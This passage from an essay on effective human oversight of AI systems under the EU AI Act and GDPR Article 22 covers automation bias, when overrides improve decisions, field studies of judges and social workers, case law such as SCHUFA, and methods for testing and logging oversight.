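Laux and Ruschemeier's argument that oversight must be *effective* therefore matters in practice. A provider that relies only on a pop-up message has little reason, based on the research, to believe that the message works. Changes to the interface would probably do more, provided the employer also gives overseers enough time.

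Laux and Ruschemeier warn, however, that measures against automation bias may lead people to discount outputs too much. They think the Act's wording gives providers a reason to encourage this, because over-reliance is the only bias it mentions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment already ignored much of the advice, so a stronger warning might only have increased wrongful overrides, in which a person replaces a correct output with an incorrect decision.

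Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. This would let the requirements change as evidence accumulates. For now, it would also require providers to make a difficult judgement, since findings on causes and remedies often conflict.

### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

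In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents and argued that they assume overseers have abilities that people lack. People fail to catch many wrong outputs and override some correct ones, and the usual remedies, such as training, have inconsistent effects.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also summarises the criticism that human oversight is ironic, because organisations often buy an AI system to get better decisions than people make and then appoint the same people to correct it.

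Green's second objection is that oversight rules that fail also do harm, because they make flawed tools look acceptable and shift responsibility to the people with the least control over those tools. If a hiring tool discriminates, for example, its vendor can point to the recruiter who checks its results, and the employer can blame the recruiter for missing an error. Before a public body adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

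Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence is mixed but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They cite cases in which operators found errors, and research on when people succeed. In their view, an overseer is effective if she can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has control over her own actions and intends to reduce the risk. A bored or exhausted overseer may lack control over her own actions even if she meets the other conditions.

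They also describe a design in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if there are several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people make more accurate decisions this way. The design suits classification tasks with a known right answer better than hiring, where recruiters may reasonably disagree about who is best.

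Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Corrêa and colleagues link it to a broad sense of fairness that includes accountability and empathy. A rejected applicant may want a person to answer for the decision, even if that person predicts job performance no better than the tool. This is a good reason for keeping a human involved, but not for relying on that person to catch errors.

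The AI Act itself answers part of Green's criticism, because a vendor cannot use a recruiter's checks to excuse an inaccurate tool.

His worry is more justified where human involvement helps exempt a system from the high-risk rules. One exemption in Article 6(3) covers systems that detect patterns in earlier decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may lead the reviewer to rely on such a system anyway. Providers assess for themselves whether their system is exempt, and exempt systems are not subject to the duty to address automation bias.

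The experiments only partly support Green. In the knee experiment, clinicians who had been right on their own stayed right in about three-quarters of the cases where the AI was wrong, so people can sometimes do what oversight rules require. But success varied greatly between experiments, and an employer cannot tell from a job title or a training certificate how its overseers will perform.

Green's demand for evidence before use is therefore stronger than his claim that people lack the ability. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. A basic test need not be expensive. The logistics company could give each recruiter 50 fictitious applications, ten with a known error in the tool's output, under their normal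 time limit, and count how many errors each recruiter finds.

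## When does an override make the decision better?

An employer can test a recruiter with 50 fictitious applications, planting errors in ten of the tool's outputs. The test can measure the share of the planted errors that she corrects and the share of the 40 correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Whether her overrides improve decisions depends on both shares and on how often the tool is wrong in real use.

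### The accuracy condition

Consider a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to shortlist or reject an applicant. Let *p* be the probability that the system is right. Let *H* be the share of its errors that the overseer overrides, and *F* the share of its correct outputs that she overrides. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding an error always produces a correct decision, and overriding a correct output always produces an error. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if

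(1 − *p*)*H* > *pF*, which is the same as *H*/*F* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose the tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases (*p* = 0.95), and the recruiter overrides 40% of its errors and 5% of its correct outputs. On average, she corrects 20 errors and creates 47.5 new ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92.25%. She is eight times as likely to override an error as a correct output, but because the tool produces 19 correct outputs for every error, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to improve accuracy. If she overrode only 2% of correct outputs, she would create 19 errors and still correct 20, a net gain of one case.

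The same recruiter would have done well in the employer's test, correcting four of the ten errors among 50 applications and creating two new ones. But errors are far more common in the test than in her real work, so the employer should apply her *H* and *F* to the tool's real error rate before drawing conclusions. Even that calculation may overestimate her performance, because people tend to catch fewer errors when errors are rare.

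Overrides can do much more good if the overseer knows where the tool is weak. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 applicants took parental leave, and the tool is wrong about 24 of them. Within this group *p* is only 0.4, so *H*/*F* needs to exceed only 0.67. If the recruiter overrides only within this group, correcting 80% of the errors and spoiling 20% of the correct outputs, she fixes about 19 cases and spoils about three. Overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96.6%. She can do this only if someone has told her about the weakness or she has found it herself, so the usefulness of the override power depends heavily on how well the overseer understands the system.

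### When one kind of error is worse

Accuracy counts all errors as equally bad. If they are not, overrides are worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*H* times the harm from an uncorrected error exceeds *pF* times the harm from a wrongful override.

If all 1,000 outputs are rejections, an uncorrected error means turning away a suitable applicant, and a wrongful override means interviewing an unsuitable one. With the original figures, the recruiter's overrides lead to interviews for 20 suitable applicants and about 48 unsuitable ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong rejection is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a pointless interview. Applicants would probably say it is. The employer may disagree, because it pays for the interviews while applicants suffer most of the harm from wrong rejections. If the number of interviews is fixed, each interview with an unsuitable applicant also takes a place from someone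 else.

The argument for overrides is strongest when the harm is rare and grave. A hospital system might be right about 999 of every 1,000 patients it marks as safe to send home, while the remaining patient is about to have a heart attack. If doctors catch half of these cases but also keep 10% of the healthy patients in overnight, accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 90%. The overrides are still worthwhile if missing one heart attack is worse than about 200 unnecessary nights in hospital.

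However, a hospital that values caution so highly could also set the system to keep more patients in. The doctors' overrides improve on that only if the doctors choose the extra patients better than the more cautious setting would, for example because they can see that a patient is pale and sweating.

### Sensitivity and response bias

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise. Here the signal is an error in the system's output, *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate.

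The theory distinguishes *sensitivity*, which is how well the overseer can tell errors from correct outputs, from *response bias*, which is how readily she reports an error given the same evidence. A count of overrides depends on both. Under the theory's standard mathematical model, the three recruiters below have the same sensitivity but different response biases. The last column counts a wrongful override as one unit of harm and an uncorrected error as ten.

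| Recruiter | Errors corrected, of 50 | Errors created, of 950 | Accuracy | Net benefit if uncorrected errors are ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager to override (*F* = 20%) | 35 | 190 | 79.5% | 160 |
| Moderate (*F* = 5%) | 20 | 47.5 | 92.25% | 152.5 |
| Reluctant (*F* = 0.5%) | 6 | 5 | 95.1% | 55 |

The reluctant recruiter does best if all errors are equally bad, although she leaves 44 of the tool's 50 errors in place. She does worst if uncorrected errors are ten times as bad as the others. An employer that tells its recruiters to be more sceptical may move them up the table without making them better at recognising errors. To improve sensitivity, it would have to change what they can see or know, for example by giving them the full CV and enough time to read it.

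The theory is harder to apply when the error is unfairness. A researcher can establish whether a scan shows a tumour, but Langer and colleagues explain that measuring how well people detect unfairness first requires choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose an applicant has no recent experience because she spent the last two years on parental leave, and the tool marks her down for the gap. One expert considers this unfair, while another considers recent experience relevant to the job. If the recruiter overrides the result, the first expert counts the override as a hit and the second counts it as a false alarm. An employer therefore has to decide what counts as unfair before it can calculate *H* and *F* for fairness, and discrimination law limits that choice.

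### What field studies found

The most informative studies of real overrides come from the United States and concern fairly simple statistical tools that turn case records into a risk score. These studies are better evidence of how people use discretion than of how people would oversee a current AI system.

The most discouraging results concern bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. A points-based tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations.

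To assess these overrides, the researchers had to separate skill from leniency, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct even if she predicts it well. They therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 85% with the lowest scores.

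The researchers also had to estimate missing outcomes, since nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. They could do this using differences between lenient and strict judges, because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift.

The researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and that 69% did worse than a random choice of whom to release, although the 69% figure is imprecise. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers estimated that releasing everybody would have led to misconduct in 14.7% of cases, compared with 15.9% among the defendants the judges released. The judges therefore tended to detain people who were less risky than those they let go.

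The other 10% of judges outperformed the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for similar defendants, but made better use of information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant committed a serious violent offence while on release. Experience did not predict skill, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

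These judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. The report included some facts the tool did not use, such as details of the charges and warnings from pretrial staff, but the judges had little chance to learn anything else. Overseers with more time and information might do better, although the skilled minority of judges worked under the same conditions.

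Public pressure did not improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow detention recommendations shortly before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. This looks like a shift in response bias without any gain in sensitivity.

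Child-protection workers did better in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which used a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as a test. Staff there answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and decided.

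Staff often made up for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the score understated the risk, compared with about 30% of the other cases. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the understated group, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff recognised real problems and did not simply ignore the score.

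They were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases flagged this way, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. These percentages do not translate directly into *H* and *F*, because a correctly calculated score does not settle whether an investigation is justified. Still, staff were more willing to depart from a wrong score than from a right one, even when they needed permission.

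De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why this worked, but they suggest some likely reasons. Staff could still consult the original records, which contained the correct information, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. For the recruiter, the equivalent would be a full CV and some experience assessing applicants without a score.

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another US county that supports the same conclusion. Teams of social workers could see a risk score for some reported families but not for others, and they were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 29% lower among children for whom the teams could see the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Notes from the teams' discussions showed that, with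 the score available, they paid more attention to facts it did not cover, such as the new allegation and who had custody.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best it could have done. They concluded that workers who had the score did as well or better. The estimate is imprecise, but it agrees with their finding that workers identified some children with high scores who later came to little harm.

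### When an override reflects a different aim

Some overrides that look like prediction errors are deliberate. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. For nonviolent offenders with low scores, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail. According to the 2019 working paper, judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations, and the tool did not clearly reduce reoffending.

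One reason was age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If the judges had followed every recommendation, the probability of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. The actual relative increase was 4 points.

Many of these lenient decisions were mistakes if the only aim is to reduce reoffending, but at least some were correct if the law also allows a court to consider how blameworthy a young offender is. The value of *p* therefore depends on what the decision is for. This objection matters less for bail, because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Hiring is closer to sentencing. A tool may correctly predict that an applicant would sell well, but a recruiter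 may still have a good reason to reject the applicant that the tool does not measure, such as a history of bullying colleagues.

### Overrides that favour one group

Discretion can also produce unequal treatment of people with equal scores. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that recommendations in favour of lenient bail widened the gap in outcomes between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because decision-makers differed in how closely they followed the recommendations.

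Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a similar pattern in more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges rejected the recommendation disproportionately often for Black offenders, whose jail terms were on average a month longer than those of comparable white offenders. About 14% of offenders reoffended when judges accepted the recommendation, compared with almost 26% when they chose jail instead. The difference in reoffending does not prove that the rejections were mistakes, because judges may have correctly identified people who were more likely to reoffend.

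Other studies found no such harm, and some found a benefit. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff's willingness to follow the tool did not vary by race in a way that would have made existing disparities worse. Grimon and Mills estimated that the algorithm alone would have increased the disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income families, an increase the social workers avoided. About a third of the bail judges treated white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally than the tool did, and the judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to be fairer.

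An employer therefore needs to calculate *H* and *F* separately for different groups. Suppose a recruiter corrects 60% of wrong rejections of men and 20% of wrong rejections of women. If the groups are equally large and the tool makes the same number of errors about each, her overall *H* is 40%, as in the first example. That average doesn't show that her overrides introduced discrimination into a process where the tool had treated both groups alike.

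### Skill loss and better systems

An overseer may become worse at catching errors if she rarely works without the system. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. After they began using AI routinely, the rate in colonoscopies they did without it fell to 22.4%.

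The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have changed between the periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, which was not a statistically significant difference. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI,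 but showed no lasting gain or loss once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. However, three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and a few months with AI may be too short to reveal a slow decline.

Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found better results in later colonoscopies among those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, individual talent could explain the difference. Skill loss is therefore a plausible risk, but its size and duration are uncertain. All three studies measured how well doctors found growths themselves, not how well they corrected an AI.

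The accuracy condition becomes harder to meet as systems improve, even if the overseer loses no skill. *H* must be more than 19 times *F* at *p* = 0.95, more than 99 times at *p* = 0.99, and more than 999 times at *p* = 0.999. If a system is right 99% of the time and an overseer overrides 2% of its correct outputs, she will lower its accuracy even if she catches every error, because *H* cannot exceed 100%.

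*H* may also fall, because a better system makes fewer obvious mistakes and gives the overseer less practice at spotting them. *F* may fall if she comes to trust the system and overrides it less often. The relative size of these two effects will vary. If an update removes the subtle errors and leaves a few absurd ones, *H* could rise instead.

High average accuracy can also be temporary. The tool's *p* may drop suddenly if the vendor releases a faulty update or the company starts recruiting in a country whose diplomas the tool cannot read. The overseer may then have many more errors to correct. Practising on applications with the scores hidden would help her keep the skill to do this, and the employer should tell her promptly when the tool or the applicant pool changes.

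### What accuracy leaves out

Defenders of the override power can accept these calculations and reply that accuracy is only part of its purpose. Acting on an accurate output can still wrong a person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for effective oversight, lists unfair, degrading and privacy-violating outcomes among the risks of AI. Suppose the tool infers a chronic illness from the gaps in an applicant's CV and correctly predicts that she will often be absent. A recruiter who disregards the prediction may forecast the applicant's attendance less accurately, but protects her dignity and may prevent unlawful discrimination.

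Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a student with poor marks. An assessment system may record the marks correctly, but a teacher who talks to the student may learn that they have an undiagnosed learning disability or have to care for younger siblings. The teacher can then offer a later deadline or a different form of assessment. Because the system's output was correct by its own standard, an accuracy test would not count this override as an improvement.

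The power to override also makes it possible to contest a decision. Successful challenges may be too rare to affect the tool's average accuracy, but if nobody could reverse a result, an applicant could explain her parental leave and the employer would still be unable to change the outcome.

Finally, nobody can measure *H* in advance for an unforeseen failure. Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that people are better than AI systems at judging unusual individual cases. The software fault in Allegheny County supports this to some extent, because staff compensated for wrong scores before anyone told them the scores were wrong.

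These arguments do not excuse every bad override. The bail judges had full discretion, but they typically asked the defendant no questions at the video hearing. Their discretion made decisions less accurate and gave defendants little opportunity to be heard. A person detained unnecessarily also has a claim to dignity. The EDPS defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive effect on outcomes, including harm, fairness and accountability as well as the quality of decisions. By that standard, an employer cannot defend harmful overrides merely by saying that a human made them.

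Article 14 does not make the override power conditional on the overseer's accuracy, so a vendor cannot remove it just because many recruiters use it badly. The evidence on *H* and *F* matters more for the employer's duty to appoint competent overseers, and for who is liable when a wrongful override causes harm. If an employer finds that a recruiter's overrides do more harm than good, it can give her better information or more time, or assign someone else. It cannot meet its duty by keeping her as overseer without the authority to override.

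## How can an authority or court tell a real override power from a nominal one?

Suppose an inspector visits the logistics company in 2028. The company shows him that its recruiter can override any result, but according to its records she changed only two of the last 3,000 rejections. The company says this is because the tool is very good. The inspector suspects that the oversight is nominal, meaning that a person may override results on paper but in practice cannot or does not.

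No authority or court has decided such a case under Article 14. Courts have dealt with a similar dispute under the GDPR, because one of its stricter rules does not apply if a human really took the decision.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

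The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put an employee at the end of an automated process. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. The authorities also tell companies to record in their data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

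The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to banks and other companies. A person who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, took the decisions.

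The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually could not. The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person has not objected.

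A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of February 2025, shows what people are entitled to when Article 22 applies. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

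Such an explanation could show the applicant rejected by the screening tool that she would have passed without the two-year "gap" in her CV. She could then tell the recruiter that the gap was parental leave.

### Symbolic human intervention

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in several cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. It argued that employees in its risk team had made these decisions, and the lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

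The Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that the human intervention had been little more than symbolic, and noted that the drivers had been given no chance to be heard. Uber therefore had to tell them how it had made the decisions. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" to allocate work.

The Uber judgment concerns what the employees did, whereas *SCHUFA* concerns how much the score influenced the outcome. An employer could fail on either ground. For example, a recruiter might spend ten minutes on each file and still follow the score every time, or reverse a few results at random without reading the files.

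The GDPR also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles. An employer that can show a job description but no evidence of what its recruiter does is therefore in a weak position.

Austria's courts considered the same issue in a case about the public employment service, which had developed an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work. Counsellors had the final say. The data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition that December. In December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*, the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside, ruling that the lower court had to examine how strongly the algorithm's result determined what the counsellors did, because their formal right to decide did not settle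 the matter.

The prohibition came before the planned nationwide launch, so the courts had little evidence of how counsellors would use the system in normal operation. An authority that intervenes early can prevent harm, but it has to predict whether people will use their override power.

### When does an unused power trigger Article 22?

If nobody uses an override power, a decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the software meets every requirement of Article 14 of the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier draw a similar conclusion from *SCHUFA*, arguing that a decision may still count as automated when the provider and the deployer have both met their duties under the AI Act and the overseer knows about automation bias. The European data protection authorities were more optimistic in 2021, when they said that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22.

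Article 22 already applies, so the logistics company cannot wait until December 2027 to find out whether its recruiter has real influence. The company is normally responsible under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a vendor that only supplies the system usually has no influence over the personal data its customers process with it, so the vendor does not share this responsibility unless a contract provides otherwise.

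The Court has not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The overall rate of agreement can mislead, because *SCHUFA* concerned what happened to people with low scores. Suppose the tool marks 100 of 400 applicants as "suitable" and 300 as "reject", and the recruiter turns down 40 of the first group and all of the second. She has followed the tool for every applicant it marked "reject", even though departing from it in 10% of all cases looks like independent judgment.

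It is also unclear whether a person draws strongly on a score if she examines each case carefully and nearly always agrees with it. On a strict reading she does, because the outcome almost always follows the score. On a narrower reading, she does not rely on the score if she would have reached the same result without it. The narrower reading seems more sensible, because under the strict one an employer could avoid Article 22 by buying a less accurate tool that its recruiters had to correct more often. But *SCHUFA* does not settle the point, and an employer relying on the narrower reading would need evidence that its recruiters would have reached the same results without the score.

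The employer can get that evidence from an experiment. It selects 200 applicants whom the tool has marked "reject" and hides the result for a random half of them. Suppose the recruiter shortlists 18 of the 100 whose result she can't see, but only two of the 100 whose result she can. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the tool's output is strongly influencing her. If she shortlists two in each group, her agreement with the tool probably reflects her own judgment. The experiment measures the tool's influence and not its accuracy, so the employer can run it without knowing which applicants were suitable, but cannot use it to tell whether the influence is good or bad.

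### Why adding a human does not change the risk class

Human involvement matters less when classifying a system under the AI Act than when applying Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, it has no effect on whether an Annex III system is high-risk.

The Annex III part of the draft also makes it hard for vendors of screening tools to use the exemptions, because it interprets them narrowly as exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system that scores or ranks the material for a decision does more than a "narrow procedural task". A system that gives a specific recommendation on a case is not "preparatory", because the European Commission considers that it plays a decisive role in the assessment. For classification, the draft assumes that a specific recommendation matters, whereas a court applying Article 22 has to look at how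 people actually use the recommendation.

The draft comes closest to describing real oversight when it discusses "proper human review", a condition of the exemption for systems that check completed human decisions for unusual patterns. According to the European Commission, "proper" means meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer should consider the system's result together with the material behind the original assessment, and the system should give information about a discrepancy, not just flag it. An inspector could use this description as a guide to Article 14, although the draft does not apply it there.

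The Commission had not published the final guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by early December 2026. It had extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July and planned to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). When the draft appeared, Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that further guidelines would cover the obligations for high-risk systems. Those would be more useful to the inspector, but they have not been published either. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) lists neither document among the topics that national representatives discussed on 18 November.

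### Can anyone prove automation bias?

The inspector might try to show that the recruiter follows the tool because of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier identify two obstacles.

A single decision rarely proves anything about automation bias, because even careful people follow some wrong outputs. In the knee-scan experiment, when the output was wrong and the clinicians had been right on their own, they followed it about a quarter of the time. A recruiter who misses one error may therefore have been careful and unlucky. But a careful reviewer who misses one error in four would miss five out of five only about once in a thousand times. Five misses would be much stronger evidence, provided the errors were unrelated, since five CVs with the same hidden flaw give the inspector little more evidence than one.

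Researchers usually establish automation bias through experiments, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a company's oversight process after the event would often cost too much. A standard psychological test might be cheaper, but none exists for this purpose. They point to the Implicit Association Test, which aims to measure unconscious associations about social groups. Psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour, so a similar test for automation bias might carry little weight in court.

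The second obstacle is that the right outcome is often unknown. An inspector can check whether a job applicant has a driving licence, but not whether the applicant would have been the best warehouse manager. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of AI that assists courts. Only another legal procedure can establish whether a judgment was correct, so there is no independent answer by which to assess the judge's reliance on the system.

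They conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias occurred or that an arrangement is prone to it. A psychologist could examine what the company told the recruiter about the bias, how the interface presented results, and whether the timing of her decisions suggests she was inattentive. The Court of Justice relies heavily on the parties for facts and has considered experts' credentials in past disputes about uncertain science. Most disputes over Article 14 would start before national authorities and courts, which have their own rules on evidence.

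Because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, Laux and Ruschemeier think bias could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty. An isolated mistake would not be enough, since even well-designed oversight will not prevent every case of bias.

### Proving that nobody could or did check

The inspector may not need to prove bias. Oversight is also nominal if the recruiter lacks permission to change results, has too little time to read the files, or doesn't open them. These facts are easier to establish than the recruiter's state of mind, and they don't depend on who the best applicant was.

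Suppose the records show that the recruiter opened the CV in only 90 of the 3,000 rejections and confirmed half of the rejections within four seconds. Even if the tool was right every time, she did not check the other 2,910 CVs. If the provider's instructions required her to read every rejected CV, the company did not use the system as instructed. The inspector could also compare her daily quota with the time a proper review takes, and ask what happened to colleagues who overrode results.

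Time records can be misleading. A recruiter may need only four seconds to see that an applicant lacks a compulsory licence, or she may have read the CV on paper or in another program. A long interval may only mean that she left the file open during lunch. The inspector should therefore talk to her and watch her work before concluding that she accepted the system's recommendations without reviewing them.

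A high number of overrides can mislead as much as a low one, since a company could tell its recruiters to change a few of a hiring tool's results each week to make the records look better. An inspector would learn more by checking whether recruiters override the tool mostly in cases where it is known to be weak.

### Checklists and practical tests

Companies and auditors need ways to check oversight before something goes wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to empirical tests.

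A checklist turns Article 14 into statements an auditor can tick off. Sample items include whether someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to trust outputs too much, whether she has received adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. A company can answer these questions in an afternoon and repeat the exercise for every system it uses.

But the logistics company could truthfully tick all three boxes while its recruiter confirmed a rejection every four seconds. A longer list would help only up to a point. Langer and colleagues observe that auditors could add requirements endlessly, such as ones on the overseer's skills or how long she may work without a break. They also note that nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the assessment, or whether signs of a problem should trigger a new one.

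In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare different designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. These tests provide direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they require people who know how to plan and interpret them. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and a software update or a change of staff may outdate them.

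A small test can also produce a very uncertain result. If a recruiter catches four of ten planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be between 12% and 74% (the 95% confidence interval). If she caught 40 of 100, the range would narrow to about 30% to 50%. With one error in every five applications, a test with 100 errors would require 500 fictitious applications, which would take her about 17 hours to review at two minutes each.

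The company could instead have ten recruiters review 50 applications each, which would take each recruiter an hour and 40 minutes. The range would be somewhat wider because recruiters differ, and the company would learn little about any one of them. But it would learn how well its arrangement works, which is what an authority would mainly want to know.

| Method | Main cost | What it can show | Main weakness |
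|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | A few hours of an auditor's time | Whether training, instructions and controls exist | The company can pass although nobody checks the outputs |
| Test with planted errors | Staff time and expertise in research methods | How many errors overseers catch under test conditions | People may behave differently when they know about the test |
| Comparison with hidden results | Extra time for cases reviewed without the tool | How strongly the output influences decisions | It cannot show whether the influence improves decisions |
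| Review of records | Storage and analysis | What overseers opened, changed and confirmed in real work | The records cannot show what they were thinking |

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an empirical test when a checklist does not give a clear answer. For the logistics company, the test could be triggered when recruiters open less than a set share of the rejected CVs, such as half. Setting that threshold in advance also helps because, as they note, without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

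Testing costs are a greater burden for small companies. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the requirements could discourage small businesses without a compliance department from using AI at all. A vendor could reduce these costs by supplying a set of fictitious applications with known errors, which each customer could run under its own working conditions. Customers should not rely only on the vendor's own results, because the vendor's testers do not work under the customer's quota.

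Article 77 of the Act also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system when the documentation is not enough to establish a breach. Such a test could show that the tool misreads parental leave, but the authority would also have to study how the recruiter uses the tool to find out whether she notices the error.

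### What the logs must record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

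The Act gives a specific list only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record at least:

- when each use started and ended
- the database against which the system compared the data
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

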